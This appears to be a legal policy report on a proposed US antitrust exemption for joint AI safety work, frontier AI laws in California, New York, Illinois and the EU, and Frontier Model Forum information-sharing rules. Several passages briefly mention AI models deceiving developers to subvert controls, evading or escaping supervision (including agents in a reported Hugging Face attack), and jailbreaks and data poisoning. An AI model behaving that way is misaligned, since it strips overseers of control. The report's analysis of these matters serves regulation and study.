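Companies still could not use the delay clause to fix prices, since a price agreement does not delay or limit AI. Market allocation is harder to rule out. For example, one developer might promise to hold back its biology models and another its cybersecurity models, both citing the danger of weapons. Each promise limits the release of AI, but together they would leave each company with a field to itself. Only the requirements of good faith and exclusive purpose could prevent this, and a court might infer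 from the lack of an explicit bar that Congress left it out deliberately.

### What counts as an exclusive purpose

Under the bill's definition of an exclusive purpose, "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action" may be for other purposes. The bill gives no percentage or example. The test works well for actions that come in parts. If two companies exchange 98 files about a security flaw and two about marketing, a court can call the marketing files insubstantial. But when a single technique does two jobs, the test works badly, because nobody can separate the part of the deception detector that catches lies from the part that catches coding mistakes.

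Developers will often foresee a capability gain that they did not seek, and the bill does not specify whether such a gain counts as another purpose. Lawyers commonly distinguish what people aim at from what they merely know will happen, which would make a foreseen gain a side effect. The clause on coordinated delay supports this reading. Any company that joins a pause knows that it will face less pressure to compete as a result. If foreseen benefits counted as purposes, almost no delay would qualify and the clause would be useless. Courts try to avoid such results, and they normally give the same phrase the same meaning throughout a statute.

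Under this lenient reading, the developers have a good case if the safety team would have built the detector anyway and only noted that it might help the coding product. But if the product team paid half the cost to get fewer bugs, a court would probably not call that part insubstantial. A careful company might therefore keep its product staff out of the project and off the correspondence, whether or not this changed the research.

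The June draft judged exclusive purpose by how the information or assistance was used, and allowed no more than an insubstantial part to serve other ends. A court could have checked this from what the companies did, without having to work out their motives. But protection for an exchange in spring might have depended on how a product team used the information in autumn. The July bill judges an action by its purpose, but a separate clause on later use brings back some of that uncertainty.

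### Limits on later use

A company that receives information or assistance keeps its exemption only if it uses what it receives for a covered purpose and has "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. This condition is the bill's main way of separating safety work from capabilities work. It also avoids the doubt about such limits under the 1993 statute, because each company must restrict its own use to keep the exemption.

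The controls only have to "limit the extent" of other uses, so the drafters apparently expected to tolerate some. The condition applies to the recipient, so a company that shared a technique in good faith would seemingly keep its protection even if its partner misused it. It is also unclear whether the condition covers new results. If one developer lends engineers to another and they help it invent a better training method, the method is arguably neither information nor assistance that the second developer received.

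### Lawsuits and injunctions

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so companies that are sued would have to raise it and show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill specifies. Because these are questions of fact, a plaintiff with a plausible complaint could often obtain the companies' files before the court decided whether the exemption applied. The bill would therefore improve developers' chances of winning more than it would reduce the cost of a lawsuit. If a company failed to prove the defence, the plaintiff would still have to prove a violation.

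The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law even if the companies had a genuine security purpose. The government would have to show that the conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Developers could lose on this ground if they pooled research on autonomous improvement and sped it up, or if they agreed to cut back testing, which the wording of the delay clause would otherwise allow. This is the only provision under which a gain in capability could itself count against joint work with a proper purpose, and only if it increased a covered risk. Private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the FTC could not use this provision.

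Latta's June draft would have let the Attorney General or the FTC remove the exemption simply by determining that companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill drops the FTC's role, requires proof in court and replaces harm to competition with harm to security as a ground for removal. A delay made in good faith would stay exempt even if it sharply raised customers' prices, as long as it did not increase covered risks.

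Just Security argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. This is more convincing for exchanges, which are subject to the express bar and the limits on later use, than for delays, where the main safeguards are a confidential notice and the purpose test. The exemption would not apply abroad, so developers that delayed a worldwide release together could still face a case under Article 101 in the European Union.

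### Who wrote and supported the bill

Google was the only leading AI developer among the fourteen organisations that endorsed the bill when it came out. The others included technology trade associations, the conservative America First Policy Institute, and groups that campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, such as the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI. OpenAI said in September that it did not need an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to NDTV Profit.

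Supporters wanted the bill for different reasons. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's lead Republican in the Senate, presented it as a defence against espionage by "Communist China" in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Encode AI emphasised loss of control as well as theft. The bill's list of risks covers both concerns. Theft and misuse by covered nations came fifth on the list in June, but in July the drafters moved it to the top and added the word "distilled".

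The sponsors expect companies to coordinate through bodies such as NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and the Frontier Model Forum. The bill does not require this, so two companies could also coordinate directly.

### Status in December 2026

The exemption had not become law by early December 2026, and no amended text appears to have come out since July. Its backers have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. They do not seem to have succeeded on the House floor. Latta's amendment is missing from its alphabetical place in the House Rules Committee's July list of amendments for debate.

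Press reports in September suggested more progress in the Senate. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. NDTV Profit cited an unnamed person who said that the defence bill had absorbed the Schiff and Banks proposal. Neither report shows that either chamber had adopted the exemption. A Senate committee sent its version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), to the full Senate more than five weeks before Schiff and Banks introduced theirs. A vote to begin floor debate failed on 14 July, and the Senate had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk. The senators may have got their language into the committee's version or into a package of amendments under negotiation. They may have used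 amendment 6561, which the Congressional Record shows Schiff and Banks submitted, but submitting an amendment does not change a bill.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties pushed for tighter controls on chip exports to China in the negotiations over the final defence bill. Renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity Act was also under negotiation. This matters to the antitrust exemption because its drafters borrowed their definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from that Act. If the Act lapsed, a court would probably still read the definitions as they stood, but Congress could avoid the question by writing them out in the exemption.

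If Congress does not pass the exemption before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican cosponsor, already lead a new House caucus on AI safety with the Democrat Don Beyer, and the caucus plans to help write AI bills.

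## Safety, catastrophic risk and safety protocols in frontier AI laws

Congress has not yet regulated the most capable AI models, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. Their laws all deal with severe risks from AI. They define harms, incidents that a developer must report, and documents that it must write, but none of them defines safety research. The main document they require is a *safety protocol*, a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, which the U.S. laws call a frontier AI framework.

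A consortium could still use a law's list of risks to define the scope of its research. The list would exclude many subjects but little capability-enhancing work.

### The enacted laws and the proposals

California's legislature passed its first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that, while SB 53 was before the legislature, its drafters folded the definition of "dangerous capabilities", a term for what a model can do, into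 the definition of "catastrophic risk", a term for the damage it might cause.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* changed in a similar way. The original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Lawmakers later replaced the text with one close to California's and dropped the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that enforcement starts in January 2027.

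Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the Springfield Business Journal describes as modelled on the California and New York bills. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties, including an annual outside audit, start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It places extra duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*. These providers can use the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

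Two federal texts are only proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 to collect comments, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July, the day other members introduced the antitrust exemption, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. That bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it before then.

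In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a rival bill, SB 3444, in February 2026. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on the model. It does not appear to have passed.

### How the laws define severe harm

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a stated scale. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's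 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does too, so the three share a column in the table.

| | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | EU AI Act and its code | FRONTIER Act (proposal) | SB 3444 (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| Deaths and injuries | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident | No number | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured |
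| Property damage | More than $1 billion in a single incident | No amount | More than $1 billion in a single incident | At least $1 billion |
| Listed causes | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of the developer or user | The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for others | As in the state laws, but adds cyber weapons and covers any help that is not publicly available | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it |
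| Carve-outs | Information available elsewhere in similar form; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute; falls in share value | None in the definition of risk. The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research and AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | As in the state laws | None in the definition |
| What a safety protocol must contain | Ten topics: standards used, risk thresholds, mitigations, review before release or extensive internal use, outside assessors, updates, security of unreleased models, incident response, internal governance, risks from internal use | When to evaluate a model, levels of risk and criteria for accepting them, mitigations, who is responsible, how to update the plan | Nine similar topics, for which the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements | Seven topics: testing,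 thresholds, mitigations, outside assessors, cybersecurity, monitoring after release, when to reassess |

*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the later *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) both set a threshold of more than 50 people. The figures for SB 3444 come from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

To meet the state definition of catastrophic risk, the harm must come from a single incident as well as reach the numerical thresholds. An AI system that defrauded thousands of people through small payments over a year might therefore cost them more than $1 billion without causing a catastrophe under the statute. A model that evades its developer's control meets the definition only if this could foreseeably kill or injure enough people, or destroy enough property, in one incident.

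Under the EU definition, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers many more subjects, but it has no numerical thresholds, so it gives much less help in deciding whether a particular risk is serious enough.

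### What the laws contain instead of a definition of safety research

The three state laws come closest to a rule about joint research in their definition of *deploy*. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party. In California and New York, giving someone access for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count as deployment, and Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes. OpenAI could therefore give Anthropic an unreleased model to test without first publishing a report about it.

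This definition is based on purpose, but it also covers purposes other than safety. Developing a model includes improving it, so the same exclusion would apply if Anthropic's engineers were helping to improve the model's programming skills. The purpose also only has to be the primary one, which is an easier test to meet than the exclusive purpose required by the proposed antitrust exemption.

New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. The exemption depends on who does the research, so it covers studies of faster training as well as studies of deception. A company that worked with a university would still have to comply for its own models.

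California and Illinois describe safety work in their whistleblower protections, but only as a type of job. The protections cover employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A consortium could use those three verbs in its own definition, but it could not safely define its research as whatever these employees do, because each developer assigns the responsibilities and could give them to an engineer who also works on products.

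A draft of California's SB 1047 on LegiPlex named safety research more directly. It proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster whose primary focus would have been "research into the safe and secure deployment" of large models. SB 53 keeps the plan for CalCompute but gives it the broader task of fostering "research and innovation that benefits the public". Even the earlier wording would have allowed a lot of capabilities work, because making a model reliable enough to deploy safely also makes it easier to sell.

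The proposed federal FRONTIER Act defines 22 terms, but safety research is not among them. Illinois's proposed SB 3444 would let a developer satisfy the bill's requirements partly by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for "research and evaluations", but it does not limit the subject of the research.

The EU Act doesn't define safety research either, but its code of practice gives examples of safety measures. They include filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests and making its written reasoning easier to follow. These are methods, so a consortium could turn them into a research agenda more easily than the American lists of harms. Several also have uses beyond safety. Filtering training data, for example, can improve a model's answers.

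### Cooperation between developers and antitrust law

None of the three state laws mentions antitrust or contains a clause on cooperation between developers. The same is true of SB 3444 and of the FRONTIER Act's definitions and its rules on safety protocols, audits and incident reports. Each state law provides that its duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other law, which would include antitrust law. A state can sometimes shield private conduct from federal antitrust law, but only if it clearly adopts a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the conduct, and the three state laws do neither.

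Yet the state laws depend on some agreement among developers. A safety protocol must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and developers can hardly reach a consensus without comparing their practices. The legislatures did not protect the meetings where developers would compare them, and the requirement to describe a consensus would not excuse an unlawful agreement reached in the process.

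The problem is most serious when developers coordinate a delay. Suppose several developers agree that best practice is to hold back any model that fails a particular test, and each writes the rule into its protocol. All three states can fine a large developer that breaks its own protocol, by up to $1 million for a first violation and, in New York and Illinois, up to $3 million for later ones. The developers might then argue that antitrust law does not cover the pause because state law requires it. The argument looks weak, because the developers chose the rule among themselves and each can change its own protocol by publishing the new version with a justification.

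Developers would be in a safer legal position if they stopped work under government orders, because they would not need an agreement with each other. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this as the only way for a federal official to restrict a model for that reason. New York's original ban on unsafe releases could have had a similar effect, although it left the judgment about risk to the developer.

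The laws also reduce the need for some exchanges between rivals. Large developers must publish their protocols and summaries of their risk assessments, so a competitor can learn which dangers they test for without contacting them. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly reports with anonymised information about safety incidents. These disclosures don't replace detailed technical exchange, because developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information.

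The Illinois audits could create another channel, because an auditor hired by several rivals could see all their unredacted protocols, though each client may impose confidentiality rules. Such an auditor would resemble the shared auditor in Felstead's analysis of agreed pauses, except that each Illinois audit checks one company's compliance and gives the auditor no power to stop the others.

A joint laboratory might have its own duties, because New York and Illinois define a "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert. If the laboratory trained a model above the computing threshold, it would become a frontier developer and could have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the model, even if it had built the model only to study deception. It would need a full safety protocol if its annual revenue, together with that of any company that controlled it, exceeded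 $500 million.

### Using a statutory risk list as a research scope

If the joint laboratory's charter permitted "research on catastrophic risks as defined in SB 53", its scope would depend largely on how the word "on" was read, because the statute defines the risk but not how closely research must relate to it. A study of how models learn to make long plans is arguably research on loss of control, since a model that plans well is harder to supervise. The charter could instead permit research "to assess or mitigate" the risk, using the verbs from SB 53's definition of a safety protocol. That would exclude studies that merely concern a dangerous capability, but it would also bring back arguments about the researchers' aims.

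The drafters would also have to choose between two definitions, because SB 53 has a separate one for whistleblowers. The main definition covers only frontier models, while the whistleblower definition covers foundation models, a wider class with no minimum computing power. Researchers often test a method on small models first, and under the main definition they would have to explain how each small experiment is relevant to a frontier model.

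The statutory definition also requires a risk to be foreseeable and material, but researchers often run a test because they do not know whether a risk is material. If the test shows that the model is harmless, a critic could say that the project never concerned a catastrophic risk. A charter would need to cover possible risks as well as established ones, which would make its scope considerably wider than the statute's.

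The consortium cannot count on California to keep the statutory definition of catastrophic risk up to date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Congress could also displace parts of the state laws, since the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act describes a ban on new state obligations concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A charter that copied the definition would be more stable than one that cited the statute, but it would not benefit from any later improvements.

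The state definitions of a *critical safety incident* would be even less useful to a consortium that wanted to share accident reports, because they leave out most near misses. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

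The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has not been linked to any death or injury, so under the state definitions it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. The FRONTIER Act does not require injury for either unauthorised access or loss of control, so an escape by OpenAI's agents would be much easier to classify under it. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader still and includes serious harm to property or the environment, without a dollar threshold.

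### Bias testing, interpretability and bioweapon evaluation

The joint laboratory might, for example, propose three projects. One would test whether a model treats job applicants differently by race. Another would develop interpretability methods, which inspect a model's internal workings. The third would evaluate whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

The bias test falls outside the lists in all three state laws, the FRONTIER Act and SB 3444. Unfair hiring can harm many people, but it is not one of the listed causes and would not ordinarily kill or injure anyone in a single incident. The test could qualify under the EU Act, because systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights and the Act's recitals mention harmful bias and discrimination. But bias is not one of the four risks named in the code, so the laboratory would have to show that the bias was specific to advanced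 models and had a significant effect on the EU market.

Narrow American definitions suit developers in some respects. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticises OpenAI's June proposal for federal law because it confines safety to catastrophic risks and omits privacy, discrimination, fraud and other harms to consumers. She finds this defensible, because catastrophes are the gravest danger, but also convenient for companies that would otherwise bear continuing compliance costs. But developers that wanted to pool their bias tests in a consortium could not describe the work as catastrophic-risk research under any of the American texts.

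Interpretability is harder to fit into these categories because it is a method and the laws list harms. Researchers who want to detect a model that is trying to escape supervision can connect their project to evasion of control in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, or to loss of control in the EU code. SB 3444 has no separate category for control, so they would have to connect it to a weapon or to a crime that a model commits without human supervision. A general study of how models do arithmetic is harder to connect to any of these categories, even if it later leads to a technique for detecting deceptive models.

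Two reasonable lawyers could therefore classify the same interpretability project differently. Better measurement might narrow their disagreement, but Khan points out that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control. She also expects years of litigation if Congress displaces state laws without defining precisely where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins. Her warning is about state powers, but a consortium that used the same vague term would face the same question about its own projects.

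The bioweapon evaluation fits every list, but the American state laws cover only "expert-level assistance" and exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. A quiz based on biology textbooks would measure mostly what those laws exclude. To stay clearly within them, the laboratory would have to test whether the model can solve practical problems that textbooks don't cover, such as finding out why an experiment failed. This would be a better test of both the danger and the model's usefulness to a pharmaceutical company.

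### Why a high harm threshold does not exclude capability-enhancing work

A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage sorts research by the severity of the harm it concerns, not by its effect on a model's capabilities. Research on the most severe harms can still produce a technique that improves the model's general capabilities.

A joint project to train a model to find software flaws would also make the model a better programmer. If the software runs power grids, the project concerns a catastrophic risk, because a successful cyberattack could easily cause $1 billion in damage. Raising the threshold from $1 billion to $10 billion would not exclude the project, because an attack on a large enough grid could cause that much damage too.

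A high threshold may lead a consortium towards capabilities work. The American thresholds exclude tests for hiring bias, which do little to make a model more powerful. The remaining subjects, such as weapons design, cyberattacks and autonomous action, involve skills that only advanced models have, and testing those skills can teach researchers how to improve performance in general. Under the EU definition, too, a systemic risk must be specific to advanced capabilities.

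The FRONTIER Act would go further and count a model's usefulness in its favour. Licensed outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A developer could therefore move closer to the standard by making its model more useful as well as by making it safer. A consortium that adopted this test as its research scope could justify capability-enhancing work as safety research, even though the test may be a sensible way to regulate releases.

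To keep such work out, a charter would need a separate exclusion or a limit on how results are used. The frontier AI laws contain no wording for either, because legislators wanted to make developers manage the risks of powerful models and had no reason to stop those models from improving.

### The EU exemption for scientific research

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". This purpose-based definition is strict because, unlike the proposed U.S. antitrust exemption, it does not expressly allow an insubstantial part of the activity to serve other purposes.

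The AI Act's research exemption determines which models the Act regulates, so it does not affect whether competitors may work together. If two developers build a model only to study how deception arises, they may be exempt from the Act's duties for that model, but Article 101 on restrictive agreements still applies to their collaboration. Other provisions of the Act preserve competition law. For example, national market surveillance authorities must pass on information that may interest competition authorities. The recitals of the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourage developers to share methods and infrastructure for evaluating models, but a voluntary code cannot exempt them from Article 101.

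Like the EU's block exemption for research agreements, the AI Act's research exemption does not distinguish safety work from capabilities work. A consortium that copied the Act's phrase "scientific research and development" into its charter would therefore exclude commercial products but still allow research that could improve them.

Regulators should still find this purpose easier to check than the purpose of a safety project. If the partners put their research model on the market, they can no longer say it was used only for research, whatever their files show they first intended. Regulators would have no comparable evidence if an engineer learned a technique on the research model and later applied it to a commercial one.

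## Charters and agreements of industry and government consortia

Rival developers already work together in several bodies, including some they set up themselves and one run by the U.S. government. None of these bodies' published founding documents and agreements forbids capability-enhancing work outright. The strictest, an agreement among Frontier Model Forum members, instead limits what a company may do with information it gets from a rival.

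### The Frontier Model Forum's mission and members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it four objectives. The first was to advance AI safety research to promote responsible development, reduce risks and enable standardised evaluations of "capabilities and safety". The other three were to identify best practices, share knowledge about risks with governments and academics, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer.

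Their examples of safety research were adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail), mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight (which helps people supervise models whose work they cannot easily check), independent research access, emergent behaviours and anomaly detection. The words "such as" introduced the list, so other subjects could qualify, and whether work counted as safety research depended on its purpose. Several of the listed subjects are dual-use. For example, if people can supervise a model on harder tasks, they can usually train it on harder tasks too.

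The fourth objective went further, because it included tools for detecting cancer, which are useful but have little to do with AI safety. Two members could have proposed a joint medical model in 2023 without having to call it safety research.

The Frontier Model Forum's present mission does not include that objective. The Forum describes itself as a non-profit "dedicated to advancing frontier AI safety and security", and it uses the phrase "safety and security" in each of its three mandates: best practices and standards, science, and information sharing. It focuses "primarily" on significant risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

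The Frontier Model Forum's wording changed gradually. In 2023 its founders wrote of "safe and responsible" development. By mid-2025 the Forum was asking applicants for a commitment to "AI safety and security", although the same page still gave its aim as safe development and deployment. In June 2025 its website menu listed a workstream called "Safety Frameworks". By March 2026 the menu listed "Frontier Frameworks" instead, along with a new workstream on nuclear risks. The menu headings are not binding, but the move towards security affects what members can do together, because security includes protecting models from theft and copying, which the companies would want to do even if the public were in no danger.

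The Forum's definition of a frontier model determines who can join but does not restrict what members may study. The founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models", which, taken literally, excluded every existing model. The current definition covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore join with a model somewhat behind the leaders. The Forum loosened the definition to include more organisations that could contribute, but it still selects members for their ability to compete. A university laboratory with excellent research on deception would not qualify. The companies that do qualify are those whose cooperation is most likely to interest an antitrust enforcer.

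Applicants must also meet conditions on safety. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, in a version from June 2025, they must:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
- show that they review safety throughout a model's life, through processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment";
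- show that they support AI safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effect on society;
- take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund its safety work for at least three years.

The Forum does not define AI safety research here either. The condition on delay is more precise. It does not amount to coordinated delay, because each company still decides for itself when to hold a model back.

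The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a U.S. tax status for trade associations and similar business groups that does not exempt its members from antitrust law. The members fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on the operating board that oversees its executive director. The founders had promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds", but the Forum's current governance summary mentions only the director and the operating board. If members disagreed about whether a project counted as safety work, the companies that wanted to do the project would presumably decide.

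### What Forum members may tell each other

In March 2025, all six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The agreement covers "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI", according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

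The Frontier Model Forum defines *capabilities of concern* as those that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. This category is much narrower than "capability advances" suggests, since that phrase could cover most of what one developer would like to learn from another, including a better way to train models. The Forum has since described the agreement more carefully without changing the definition. It referred to "concerning capabilities" in February 2026, and the overview on its website, *FMF Information Sharing*, uses "capabilities of concern" throughout.

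Even the narrow definition covers information with commercial value. Autonomy, for example, makes a model dangerous if it escapes supervision, but customers also pay for it when they buy an AI agent. The Forum does not specify whether members share only their test results or also explain how a model acquired a capability. A warning that a new model can work unsupervised for several days would help a rival prepare its safeguards, while an account of the training that made this possible would help the rival build a better agent. Both are information "about" a capability of concern, and even the warning might reveal something about a product not yet on sale.

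The agreement has two other categories, threats and vulnerabilities. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, and members may share information about likely attackers and their methods. Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's "safety, security, or intended functionality". The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. All the examples involve attempts to get around a model's safeguards or corrupt its data, so they support a narrow reading of "intended functionality". Read literally, the phrase would also cover a coding model that writes faulty code.

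A technique that only makes a model better at translation is clearly outside all three categories, and the results of a test for hiring bias probably are too. But the Forum's public descriptions don't list any forbidden subjects, not even prices or release dates. The Forum does say that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, so the detailed rules may well include such a list.

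The Forum does not appear to have published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check its terms. One participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* said that without the full text it was impossible to tell how the Forum would enforce the agreement, "if at all". The public descriptions also leave out who decides whether a piece of information qualifies.

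### What Forum members may do with the information

The Frontier Model Forum has been more open about how members may use what they receive. In May 2026, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* listed nine permitted uses.

| Permitted use | What a member may do | Limit on the use |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build up intelligence on attackers | Solely for safety and security purposes |
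| Safe development of models | Inform safety-specific development, for example by generating artificial training data | The Forum's example concerns known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance | Safety and security incidents only |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and simulated attacks | Only to identify and reduce safety and security risks |
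| Safeguards | Improve defences against known attack methods | Safety and security purposes only |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and enables independent evaluations of capability and safety | No separate limit |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance | Must relate directly to AI safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | Safety and security purposes only |
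| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems | Safety- and security-relevant assessments only |

A member therefore has to stay within two lists, one of subjects and one of uses, and most of the uses must also pass a purpose test. These restrictions do more to separate safety from capabilities work than the Forum's mission statement does. A member that received a deception detector from a rival could use it to monitor its own agents, but not merely to remove bugs from a coding product. The limit is probably easier to defend under antitrust law than a general promise not to improve products, because it applies only to information the company would not have had without the exchange.

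Two of the nine permitted uses are much looser than the others. One is generating training data. For example, a company that receives jailbreaks from a rival may use them to generate data that teaches its own model to resist similar attacks. The same training might make the model better at following instructions in general, and the agreement as described does not require the company to measure or undo that gain. The other is safety research, which the agreement permits without defining. The wording closely follows the Forum's first objective from 2023, so the term remains unclear even in the Forum's most precise document.

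The Forum says it keeps the scope narrow so that it can bring together the teams that work on particular risks and give them information they can act on. It also notes that companies share less when they fear legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

In practice, members may be interpreting the three categories fairly broadly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". Such protocols are defences, but the categories all describe dangers. It makes sense to share a defence along with the danger it addresses, but the defence is more likely to also improve a product.

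The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Better handling of these prompts could reduce misuse and also stop models from refusing requests from paying scientists. The Forum reported in May that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no figures or examples to show whether capabilities also improved. It plans to extend the sharing to non-member developers.

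The agreement can cover many events that the state laws' definitions of a critical safety incident exclude. The Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs are better suited to voluntary sharing than to compulsory reports to government. It also warns that companies will withhold information if what they say in a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report.

### Sharing information about copied models

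Three Forum members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have shared information through it to detect distillation by Chinese competitors, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times in April 2026. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. The companies worry that copied models will lack safeguards against, for example, helping someone create a deadly pathogen, and that cheap imitations will take their customers. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said U.S. officials have estimated the lost profit at billions of dollars a year.

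Distillation fits the Forum's category of threats if it involves unauthorised access, which is hard to show when a genuine customer merely breaks the terms of service. The requirement that use be "solely" for safety and security is even harder to apply, because a company that acts on a rival's warning and blocks a copier protects its own revenue as well as the public.

Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the companies are unsure how much antitrust law allows them to share. Bloomberg's account seems to conflict with Meserole's testimony that Forum members had avoided even discussing the problem. They could both be true if the companies exchanged signs of copying without discussing a common response, or if Meserole was describing an earlier period. The difference between exchanging warnings and agreeing on a response would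 matter in court. If each company receives a warning and decides alone whether to close an account, it has a good defence, but if the companies keep a shared blacklist, a customer they shut out by mistake could accuse them of a boycott.

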